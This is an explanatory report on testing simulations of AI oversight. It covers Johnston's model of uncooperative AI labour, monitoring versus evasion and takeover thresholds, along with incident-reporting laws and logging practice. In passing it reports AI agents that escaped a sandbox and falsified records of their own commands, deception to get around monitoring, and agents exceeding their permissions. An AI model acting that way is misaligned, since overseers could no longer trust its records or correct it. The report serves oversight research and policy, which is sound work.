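| Supported against a named rival | The record is much more probable under the simulation than under a rival stated in advance | A perfect audit finds eight missed events, and the rival is a halved attempt rate with unlimited review |
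| Merely compatible | The record fits the simulation, but also fits plausible rivals | The number of caught events stays the same |
| Untestable with this record | No result the record could show would count against the prediction | The simulation predicts 836 missed events, and the log contains only caught ones |

Each verdict applies to one prediction, so a simulation can receive several verdicts. For example, a controlled experiment might contradict Ozer and colleagues' figure for escapes from a test environment, while their overall incident rate remained untestable.

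A contradiction between the simulation and the record may also come from an error in the observation model. If the researcher assumed too high a recall, the record could contradict a correct simulation. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) argues that wrongly rejecting a theory does more harm than failing to reject a false one, which is a reason to prefer uncertainty ranges that are too wide over ones that are too narrow. That is reasonable for science, but a company that keeps a false simulation predicting few missed events may hire too few reviewers. It should also check how many missed events would be consistent with the record.

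### Common errors

Researchers can test a simulation on its calibration data without meaning to. For example, a researcher compares a simulation with a held-out month, sees a mismatch, adds a rule about tired reviewers, and reports that the revised simulation matches. The held-out month is now calibration data, so testing the revised simulation requires a new held-out month.

Choosing which record to use after seeing the records has a similar effect. If a wrong simulation has a 10% chance of matching any one record by accident, and a researcher compares it with ten independent records, there is a 65% chance that at least one will match. Reporting all ten comparisons would show readers how many records did not match.

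Modellers can also make almost any simulation match the log by adjusting the assumed recall. Suppose a simulation predicts 600 effective events and the modeller assumes that the company catches 61% of them, but the log contains 120 events instead of about 366. Lowering the assumed recall to 20% restores the match. The lower figure might be correct, and the company can test it by planting 100 errors and checking whether monitors and reviewers together catch about 20 rather than 61. Until somebody runs that test, the match is not evidence for the simulation.

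When an audit finds no missed events, the strength of that evidence for safety depends on how likely the audit was to find none under each explanation. If the perfect audit had found none, that would have favoured the halved attempt rate over overload by about 1,300 to 1. An auditor with 10% recall would find none 43% of the time under overload and 89% of the time under the halved attempt rate, so the same result would favour the halved attempt rate by only 2 to 1.

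## A worked case: EleutherAI's oversight model checked against published data

David Johnston's 2026 model for EleutherAI is one of the few published models of oversight with enough detail for an outsider to check where each number came from. It concerns whether people will keep control as AI does more of the work of building new AI. Johnston published every equation, explained how he chose each parameter, listed several predictions and checked one of them against existing scores.

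### The model

Johnston divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools, cooperative and uncooperative. Uncooperative labour tends to make future systems harder to oversee or correct, and to pass this tendency on to its successors. New uncooperative labour comes from leakage, where people and cooperative AI produce it by accident (for example, by overlooking a flaw in the training data), and from self-propagation, where existing uncooperative AI produces more of itself. Developers' fixes stop part of both.

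Write *u* for the uncooperative share of AI labour, *H* for human labour as a multiple of AI labour, *k* for the leakage rate, *v* for the rate at which uncooperative AI reproduces compared with cooperative AI, and *x* for the share of misbehaviour that developers have fixed. If people and cooperative AI leak at the same rate, as in the central estimate, then

uncooperative production = (1 − *x*) × [*k*(1 − *u* + *H*) + *vu*].

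Over time, *u* moves towards the uncooperative share of all production. Johnston starts with *u* = 5% and *H* = 5, because he estimates that AI speeds up human developers by about 20%. For each unit of AI labour, leakage at 6.2% produces about 0.37 units of uncooperative labour (0.062 × 5.95), and self-propagation produces 0.05. Fixes remove 28% of this, leaving 0.30 out of total production of 5.9, or 5.1%. The uncooperative share therefore barely changes at first. With no human labour to dilute the self-propagation, the same calculation gives 8.0%, so the share starts to rise.

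Two further quantities determine how much of this anyone can see. Monitoring, *m*, is the accumulated stock of tools that cover known kinds of misbehaviour. Evasion, *e*, is the stock of everything that hides misbehaviour, including both deliberate tricks and the growing complexity of AI systems. The model's observability and observed rate are

*O* = *m*/(*m* + *e*) and observed rate = *O* × *u*.

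The model is a system of equations, so it has no individual agents, reviewers or queue of alerts, and two runs with the same parameters give the same result. Any spread in the results has to come from varying the parameters. Otherwise, the model can be compared with data in the same way as an agent-based model. Its hidden output is *u*, and the observation model multiplies *u* by *O*.

This observation model assumes that audits raise no false alarms, which matters at such low rates. If an audit flags 2.5% of cases and observability is 50%, the model gives a true rate of 5%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true rate would be 3.1%. Johnston also counts as uncooperative anything that a sufficiently mature later audit would flag. This category is broader than out-of-scope actions, so a log of those actions alone could not test the predicted level.

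The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so Johnston converts its results into dates by assuming that AI labour doubles every five months. Growth in AI companies' revenue suggests a doubling time of about seven months, while growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms suggest three to four. Neither measure captures how much AI contributes to building AI, so a modeller could defend a prediction that had not come true by its date by choosing a different doubling time.

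### Where the numbers come from

The starting figure of 2.5% for observed misbehaviour is a rough average of OpenAI's deception rates for ChatGPT and the sabotage rates from Google's Gram tests. It is meant to represent the share of AI-development work that undermines oversight and passes the tendency on, but most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with AI development, and Gram's workplaces are simulated. Johnston thinks Gram's built-in incentives to misbehave may make the figure too high and the greater difficulty of real AI research may make it too low, but he adjusts for neither. He also treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating, which he says is not true today but expects to become truer.

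Johnston has no direct estimate of observability. His range of 30% to 90% comes from experiments in which monitors tried to catch agents working on hidden side tasks. The experimenters knew what they had hidden, but observability in the model is the share of all misbehaviour that monitors cover, including kinds nobody has thought of. He also cites a cybersecurity figure that organisations detect about 43% of break-ins themselves, which counts only the break-ins that someone discovered. From this evidence he chose a central value of 50%, and he assumes that observability would stay there in the long run if cooperative AI remained dominant.

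Dividing the 2.5% by 50% also uses the wrong recall for the monitors that produced it. Johnston lists a recall of about 84% for the deception monitor, which gives a true rate of about 3% instead of 5%.

The fix rate describes how quickly developers fix problems they have documented. Johnston estimated it from five of Anthropic's system cards. Each card scores several models from 1 to 10 for misaligned behaviour on the same audit, and newer models score lower. After subtracting 1, the lowest possible score, he found that the remainder halved about every four months. Dividing the five-month doubling time by this half-life gives a fix rate of about 1.27, which means developers have fixed 56% of the misbehaviour they have observed. Since they have observed half of all misbehaviour, they have fixed 28% of the total.

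These scores combine how often a model misbehaves with how badly, so they are not rates. If one transcript in ten scores 5 and the others score 1, the average is 1.4. It falls to 1.2 if only one in twenty scores 5, or if one in ten still misbehaves but scores 3. Anthropic says that almost all the scenarios in its internal audit are designed to draw out concerning behaviour, so even a true rate from this audit would not show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary work.

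Later system cards provide a held-out test of the four-month half-life. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on the internal audit, which fits a continuing decline. Anthropic then reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour. The average trend could still hold despite one reversal, but the reversal is a reason to doubt that the fix rate is constant.

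The relative rate of self-propagation is 1, which means uncooperative AI reproduces as effectively as cooperative AI. No data support this value. Johnston argues that the two pools are the same kind of labour and that each could copy the other's successful strategies. Evaluators agree that current models cannot replicate on their own in the wild, but traits could also spread through poisoned training data or outputs that developers use to train the next model. Vaid's experiments on copied cheating do not provide the missing data, because they measured copying between agents at work, not between generations of models.

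Nobody has measured leakage. Johnston calculated the 6.2% by assuming that today's uncooperative share is stable and finding the leakage rate that would keep it that way. The result depends on all the other estimates, so their errors carry over into it.

### The central result

With these values, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles near 25%. It passes 10% when there is about ten times as much AI labour as human labour, roughly 1.4 years after the two become equal. Johnston calls any path above 10% high-risk, though he describes the threshold as somewhat arbitrary. He also considers the model less informative above 10%, including at the eventual 25%, because it leaves out how developers would react to so much misbehaviour.

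| Leakage rate | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | About 1.5% |
| 3.1% | Just under 10% |
| 6.2% (central estimate) | About 25% |
| 8.3% | Approaches 100% |

The first three results are Johnston's, and the last comes from solving his equations with the highest leakage rate in his calibrated range. The relative rate of self-propagation matters just as much. He finds that a rate below 0.7 would keep the uncooperative share under 10%. At 1.05, the equations have no stable level below 100%, so a 5% increase in this rate, which was chosen without data, would turn the plateau into a complete takeover.

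Observability affects both the estimate of today's true rate and the future path. The next table shows leakage recalculated by the same method, with the observed rate held at 2.5% and each observability figure applied to both the present and the long-run baseline.

| Observability | True share today | Leakage rate | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8% | 5.0% | About 6% |
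| 50% | 5.0% | 6.2% | About 25% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 8.6% | Approaches 100% |

All three rows match the published figure equally well. Johnston concludes that about three times as much monitoring would keep the share below 10%, but the amount needed depends on which row is closest to the truth. In the first row, the share stays below 10% with no extra monitoring.

### Newer audits of older models

Johnston tested the prediction that auditors should find more misbehaviour when they use better tools to re-audit an old model, because monitoring improves while the model's ability to evade auditors stays the same, which raises *O*. He used scores from Petri, an open-source audit tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. In Petri, an AI model called the investigator simulates users and tools for the model under test, and other models judge the transcripts.

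Anthropic's system cards include Petri scores for both older and new models. Johnston followed individual models from card to card and found that their scores for misaligned behaviour tended to rise. He had two AI models read the scores from bar charts and estimates the reading error at 0.1 to 0.2 points. He calls the result a postdiction because the scores already existed. He also took his fix rate from the same system cards, so this was not strictly a held-out test.

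The audit had also changed in ways that could raise the scores by themselves. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic used two investigators and three judges, and it had replaced all five with newer models by the time it tested Mythos Preview. For Claude Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic reported results from Petri 3.0, which the nonprofit Meridian Labs and AISI ran with two new investigators, two new judges and a different number of scenarios.

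Better investigators alone could produce the rise that Johnston found. In an internal audit, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview elicited concerning behaviour far more effectively than earlier investigators, although the choice of investigator did not change the overall trends between models.

This may or may not count against his explanation. If the new investigator exposed a tendency that had also affected the old AI model's real work, monitoring has improved in the sense the oversight model requires. If it created a temptation that was absent from that work, the extra misbehaviour did not exist in the period the oversight model describes.

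The choice of scenarios raises a similar problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tempting scenarios and in no others. If the share of tempting scenarios rises from 40% to 60%, its overall rate rises from 4% to 6%, even though the auditors are no better at detecting misbehavior. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because their absolute level depends on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios. Comparing scores across versions of Petri relies on that absolute level.

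A stricter judge would also raise scores. Anthropic tested whether judges favour transcripts they believe Claude wrote, and found a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Each was one of three Petri judges, so this bias would change the average by less than 0.07 points if one replaced the other. Favouritism is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test did not measure whether newer judges are stricter in general.

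Johnston's prediction of a rise in scores could have failed, because not every change raises them. When Anthropic made scenarios more realistic, Claude models' remarks about being tested fell by a median of 47%, while misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. Several models took less unprompted initiative, probably because they missed the temptations, which had become subtler.

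The May card and Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 allow a partial check because they list the same investigators and judges, although Johnston writes in a caption that the judges changed with each card. Old models' scores should hardly change between these two cards, whether better monitoring or a stricter judge explains the earlier rises. A clear increase would suggest that scores vary from run to run by more than either explanation would account for.

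To tell the explanations apart, auditors could have the old and new judges score the same transcripts, then change only the investigator, then only the scenarios. People would also need to check a sample of the newly flagged cases for false alarms. Until someone does this, the rising scores are consistent with the model but don't confirm it.

### Predictions still to test

Johnston lists four more predictions, which nobody has yet tested.

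| Prediction | Result that would count against it | What a test still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Newer audits eventually stop finding more misbehaviour in an old model's typical work | The count keeps rising | A deadline |
| Monitors catch the smallest share when the newest models do work that they have only just become able to do | Later audits add just as much to the count for easier work | Saved records of both kinds of work |
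| A sudden alignment failure causes a visible rise in observed misbehaviour | A sudden failure without such a rise | Another way of discovering the failure |
| Observed misbehaviour curves upward as AI replaces human labour | The rate stays flat or falls | Measures of AI's share of the work and of safety effort |

The third prediction holds even if monitoring is poor, because new uncooperative AI needs time to develop ways to evade it. With observability of 10%, a jump in the true share from 5% to 50% would immediately raise the observed rate from 0.5% to 5%. A gradual increase might not produce such a rise.

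The fourth applies only if developers do not change their efforts to detect and fix misbehaviour. In practice developers change these efforts constantly, so a modeller could attribute any fall in the observed rate to extra effort. A fair test would require the modeller to specify beforehand how to measure that effort and how large an effect to expect from it.

Johnston also examined how well the observed rate distinguishes good futures from bad ones. He drew seven uncertain parameters at random many times, and the uncooperative share ended below 10% in 35% of the simulated futures. It ended below 10% in 60% of the futures where the observed rate was no higher than today's when AI labour equalled human labour. An observed rate that low at that point therefore multiplies the odds of a good outcome by about 2.8. If the rate is that low when AI labour is five times human labour, the odds are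 multiplied by about 7. Both multipliers depend on the ranges he chose for the parameters.

But for every good path, he found a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely. For example, a true share of 1% with 50% observability gives an observed rate of 0.5%, while a true share of 12% with 20% observability gives 2.4%. Two points is a wide margin when today's rate is only 2.5%, and an audit of 1,000 tasks could usually tell 2% from 4%. However, changing the audit can move the result just as much, as it did when researchers made Gram's scenarios more natural.

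### A grid of models and audits

The observed rate combines *O* and *u*, so Johnston proposes testing models of different ages with audits of different ages. In the hypothetical grid below, the true rates are 4%, 5% and 6%, and both monitoring and evasion triple each year.

| | Year 1 audit | Year 2 audit | Year 3 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 model | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Year 2 model | 1.25% | 2.5% | 3.75% |
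| Year 3 model | 0.6% | 1.5% | 3.0% |

A system card usually provides one column, in which the same audit scores several models. The newest model here misbehaves most and is the best at evading audits, yet it has the lowest score in every column. In all but the last column, newer models look better than older ones. Johnston's fix rate comes from columns like these, so some of the improvement it reflects could be better evasion.

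The rows are more informative. As audits improve, the count for the oldest model rises more slowly and approaches its true rate of 4%. Dividing the original 2.0% by 4% would show that the first audit caught half of the misbehaviour. The true rates of successive models would also help Johnston estimate leakage and self-propagation.

The grid gives much less information about new models. True rates of 4.2%, 5.9% and 10.9% would produce exactly the same nine figures if the audits were somewhat weaker. Under the observability formula, the grid limits the oldest model's true rate to between 3.6% and 4.5%, but the newest model's could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. Only later audits can narrow that range, so the estimates always come late. As one response, Johnston suggests using older, better-understood models for AI development.

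The grid can also test the formula. Dividing 1 by each observed rate in the first row gives 50, 33.3 and 27.8, so the first drop is three times the second. Under the formula, this ratio must be the same in every row, as it is in the example. If the year 3 judge instead scored every model 25% higher, the ratio would be 1.5 in the first row and 2.5 in the last. A complete grid could therefore distinguish better monitoring from a uniformly stricter judge, which the published Petri scores cannot do.

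Such a test would need actual rates instead of scores that include severity, and far more data. At a rate of 2%, a Petri run of 362 investigations would find only about seven cases. Auditors would also need the old models, the old audits and a representative sample of the work those models did. Some of that work involved web searches, and Johnston notes that it would be difficult to save enough of the web to repeat them.

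EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language guide to the model, treats results that level off for old models as a sign that auditors have found nearly all the misbehaviour. But the results would also level off if audits had stopped improving. Johnston would therefore check that new audits still reveal new problems in recent models, although finding none could mean either that none remain or that monitoring has stalled.

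## Asking for the missing data: reporting rules and log fields

Many tests of oversight simulations, including Johnston's grid of models and audits, need data that only companies hold. New laws require developers to report some failures, but the reports will contain few of the numbers a simulation uses, so testers will have to ask for the rest.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

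- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

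New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same list. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Act's deadline is much shorter and runs from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, sets the reporting deadlines.

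| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duty since August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
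| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour report |
| Published | No duty to publish the reports | Yearly anonymised totals from January 2027 | Yearly anonymised totals from January 2028 |

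Both state laws exempt the individual reports from public-records requests, and the reports would reveal little about rates even to someone who could read them. California's form must include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, New York's form has the same four items. Neither list includes the number of tasks, the number of attempts or the date of detection. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so a tester who wants those fields can ask the office to add them.

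The European reports may contain more. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the code that asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Both would help a modeller test a mechanism.

California's first totals are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. They will probably omit the year's best-known case, the Hugging Face intrusion. A Cal OES official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At the same hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A total of zero could therefore mean that no incident qualified, that nobody noticed one, or that nobody reported one.

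The exclusion in California's AI law covers only deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a broader exclusion, explaining the omission partly by saying that the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion may not cover the agents that falsified records of their own commands. To be reportable, their conduct would still have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

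OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues wrote in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the state still needs to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents.

### The invented company under these laws

Suppose the invented company trained its own model, one of the 600 effective out-of-scope actions in the first month injured somebody, and reviewers caught that action.

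| First-month events | Number | Reportable in California or New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts | 1,400 | No, because they hurt nobody |
| Caught, no injury | 363 | No, unless the deception rule applies |
| Caught, with an injury | 1 | Yes, if it counts as loss of control |
| Missed, no injury | 236 | No, and nobody knows about them |

The state would receive one report about 2,000 attempts, and might not receive even that, because SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The EU's rules could also require reports of caught events that seriously damaged property, but not of harmless ones.

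The total could also hide the overload. Suppose one effective action in 600 causes an injury. At the original traffic, the company's agents injure 12 people a year and reviewers catch 61% of effective events. At double the traffic, the agents injure 24 people and reviewers catch 30%. If the company learns of injuries only from its reviewers, it files about seven reports a year either way. Injured people often complain, so the number of reports would probably rise somewhat with traffic.

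If the company runs its agents on another developer's model, California's reporting duty falls on that developer, which may never hear of the injury. The public can fill part of this gap by reporting critical safety incidents confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but Cal OES is required to review only the developers' reports.

### Blind spots in the escalation criteria

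*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined whether rules of this type catch the incidents they are meant to. The researchers wrote eight criteria for deciding when to escalate an incident and applied them to ten cases, some real and some constructed. The cases covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, psychological harm and interactions between several agents.

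They found that a criterion depends on definitions, available data and the logic of the trigger, in that order. A gap in one carries over into those after it. In the invented company, for example, a trigger for "any undetected out-of-scope action" would be useless however well it was drafted, because the company has no data on undetected actions.

Two of the weaknesses the paper identifies in current frameworks, including the EU AI Act and SB 53, matter for oversight. Officials assess each incident by itself, so they miss harm that accumulates from many small events. The rules are also written for distinct events, so they don't capture lasting conditions, such as a permanently overloaded review team. Ten hand-picked cases can show that these gaps exist, but not what share of real incidents falls into them.

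The paper proposes monitoring against a tolerance, an idea from financial regulation. The choice of measure matters a great deal. When traffic doubles at the invented company, the number of caught events stays flat, so a limit on that number would not trigger. But the doubling would trigger a rule that required the company to notify the regulator whenever more than half of its planted errors got past both monitors and reviewers.

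### Near misses in aviation

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries and defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study the paper cites, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

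These numbers matter to a tester because a simulation of oversight predicts near misses as well as harm. With only one recorded injury, the true average could be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 (at 95% confidence), whereas with 300 recorded near misses, a tester can estimate the average number of near misses to within about 12%, provided the record is complete.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, aviation's best-known collection of near misses, has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. NASA runs it, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry. NASA removes details that identify the reporter, and the FAA mostly cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim attribute the system's success to these protections and to early consultation with the industry.

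Voluntary reports still do not show how often incidents happen, because the number of reports depends on how many people choose to report. Suppose pilots report 10% of 5,000 near misses to NASA in one year and 20% of 2,500 in the next. NASA receives 500 reports each year, although near misses have halved. Protecting pilots from punishment when they report probably also affects which events they report, since those who fear a penalty have more to gain from reporting. Such reports are better for discovering a hazard than for measuring how common it is.

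Aviation can calculate accident rates because airlines have to report certain accidents and the government knows how far aircraft fly. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), McGregor attributes the public's trust in flying to this per-mile rate. Reports can also support a rate once someone has measured how complete they are. One study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's systems, so 910 reports would imply about 1,000 collisions. At least ten other reporting systems had supplemented the main one. No AI incident database has a comparable estimate.

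### Mandatory, voluntary or confidential

The case for mandatory reporting is that companies have little reason to volunteer bad news. According to one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in a central US drug and device database because they have to. Mandates can also change behaviour. When US states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by about 10%.

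But companies report only what a mandate's wording requires. Some of those states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. The terms "loss of control" and "materially increased catastrophic risk" leave at least as much room for interpretation.

Voluntary reporting can capture near misses that mandatory reporting leaves out, but only if companies take part. When the US railway regulator copied aviation's voluntary system, 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because developers compete strongly and share little technical information.

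Confidentiality encourages people to report, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results. It also does little to reassure a company that fears its own records could expose it to liability. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to liability. This could make products safer, but a tester might find only the requirement and no record of the incident behind it. He would also have governments begin with security incidents, which would cover attacks on agents before covering agents that exceed their permissions unprompted.

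In Bloomberg Government's report, Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, suggests combining mandatory reports of the most serious events with voluntary reports of near misses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that broad requirements would burden companies, yield little useful information and invite lawsuits. Jeanmarie replies that a company that took part could show a court evidence of its diligence.

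Thierer's point about workload is strong if every event needs its own report, because the invented company's reviewers recognise about 1,200 out-of-scope attempts a month, including blocked ones. The point is much weaker if the company reports only serious events individually and gives monthly totals for the rest. Totals also contain no personal conversations or instructions for repeating an attack. The legal risk remains, because a plaintiff could use a rising total as evidence that the company knew of a problem.

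For a tester, the best combination would be mandatory totals for everyone and confidential access to the underlying logs for an independent auditor. Wei and Heim warn that few systems are meant both to teach and to punish, because the two aims call for different designs. This supports choosing an auditor that does not impose fines, as aviation did with NASA.

### What to request

Bouke audited 102 evaluations and 22 incident reports and used the gaps he found to define a minimum record, with one entry for each attempt an agent makes. The first seven rows of the table below are based on his lists, and the last three add the data needed to simulate human review.

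| Field | What it pins down in a simulation | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the task was possible within the rules | Chance of legitimate completion, and the effect of impossible tasks on the attempt rate | Hopeless tasks make an agent seem reckless in general |
| Unit of attempt, budget, and whether the agent knew the budget | Number of chances per run | A score cannot become a rate per attempt |
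| Blocked and effective attempts, counted separately | Attempt rate and environment yield | Only their product is known |
| Safe stops, both tried and honoured | Chance of stopping at each attempt | Stopping is indistinguishable from failing |
| Whether a monitor did nothing, observed or halted the run | Chance that monitoring ends a run | An alert may be mistaken for prevention |
| Number of agents and any shared channel | Rate of copying between agents | Copied actions seem independent |
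| Dates of event, detection and disclosure | Delays in noticing and reporting | Recent months seem too safe |
| Total tasks, steps and agent-hours | Exposure | Counts cannot become rates |
| Alerts raised and alerts read | Review capacity | Overload can pass for good behaviour |
| Results of planted errors and random audits | Recall of monitors and reviewers | Missed events stay invisible |

Bouke designed the record around his own model and has tried the software that reads the record only on a small test run. Most of the fields describe what happened rather than his model's explanation of it, so they are still useful for other simulations.

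Some fields can be misleading even when a company supplies them. Access controls usually log every action they refuse, but an effective action enters the failure log only if somebody notices it. The invented company would then record all 1,400 blocked attempts but only 364 of the 600 effective ones. Dividing 364 by the 1,764 recorded attempts gives an environment yield of 21%, when the true figure is 30%. A modeller would overestimate the controls' strength and would need the recall figure to correct the error.

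The field for safe stops has to record attempts to stop separately from successful stops. In Bouke's audit, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up seven more times after its stop command failed. A log with only the final outcome would lead a modeller to set the chance of stopping at zero, and so to expect that repairing the stop command would change nothing.

Dates matter because an event may be detected and disclosed long after it happens. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August, 54 days later, and the case became public on 24 September, 44 days after that. Even if the event had been reportable in California, the 15-day deadline would not have started until August. With such dates for enough events, a researcher could estimate what share of June's events should be known by July and correct a simulation's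 artificial record accordingly.

### Keeping the logs long enough

Logs need to be kept long enough for investigators to request them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact version of the model and system, a description of the tools, and activity logs with sensitive parts removed. They recommend that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep more detailed records for investigators: complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, tool errors, and a history of changes to the system. For serious cases, they also recommend giving investigators secure access to the same model version to replay the event.

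One proposal is to keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. Agents that handle money or use people's accounts would have longer default periods. The proposal cites Anthropic's 2025 policy of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. Some approved customers had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing.

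If logs are deleted after 30 days, the log of an event that took 54 days to detect would be gone unless something had flagged it earlier. Keeping only flagged cases for longer can also hide the monitor's misses. The invented company's monitor flags 1,600 of the month's 2,000 out-of-scope attempts. If the company deletes all unflagged logs after 30 days, an auditor who arrives later will find only the 1,600 flagged attempts and might conclude that the monitor misses nothing.

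A company can avoid this by choosing a random 1% of tasks as they run and keeping their complete logs for a year, whether or not anything flags them. For the invented company, that means 10,000 tasks a month. This takes about a hundredth of the storage needed to keep everything and exposes far fewer people's data. It also provides a fair sample for the kind of random audit that can distinguish overloaded reviewers from better-behaved agents. The sample will contain few rare events, so the company still needs to keep flagged cases for longer.

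### Six monthly totals

A company unwilling to share any logs could still publish enough to calibrate a simple simulation. For the invented company's first month, six figures would do:

| Published figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked attempts | 1,400 |
| Effective events caught | 364 |
| Alerts raised | 6,590 |
| Alerts read | 5,000 |
| Share of planted errors caught | 61% |

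Dividing 364 by 61% gives about 600 effective events. Adding the 1,400 blocked attempts gives 2,000 attempts, so the attempt rate is 0.2% and the environment yield is 30%. Reviewers read 76% of alerts, and dividing 61% by 76% gives a monitor recall of 80%. The monitor therefore flagged 1,600 of the 2,000 attempts. The other 4,990 alerts were false, which is 0.5% of the harmless tasks.

The calculation recovers every parameter of the model, but it assumes that the planted errors are as easy to catch as real events, that the monitor flags blocked and effective attempts equally well, and that reviewers recognise every real event they read about. More planted errors make the estimate more precise. If the 61% came from 100 planted errors, the estimate of 600 effective events could range from about 520 to 710. With 1,000, the range would narrow to about 570 to 630.
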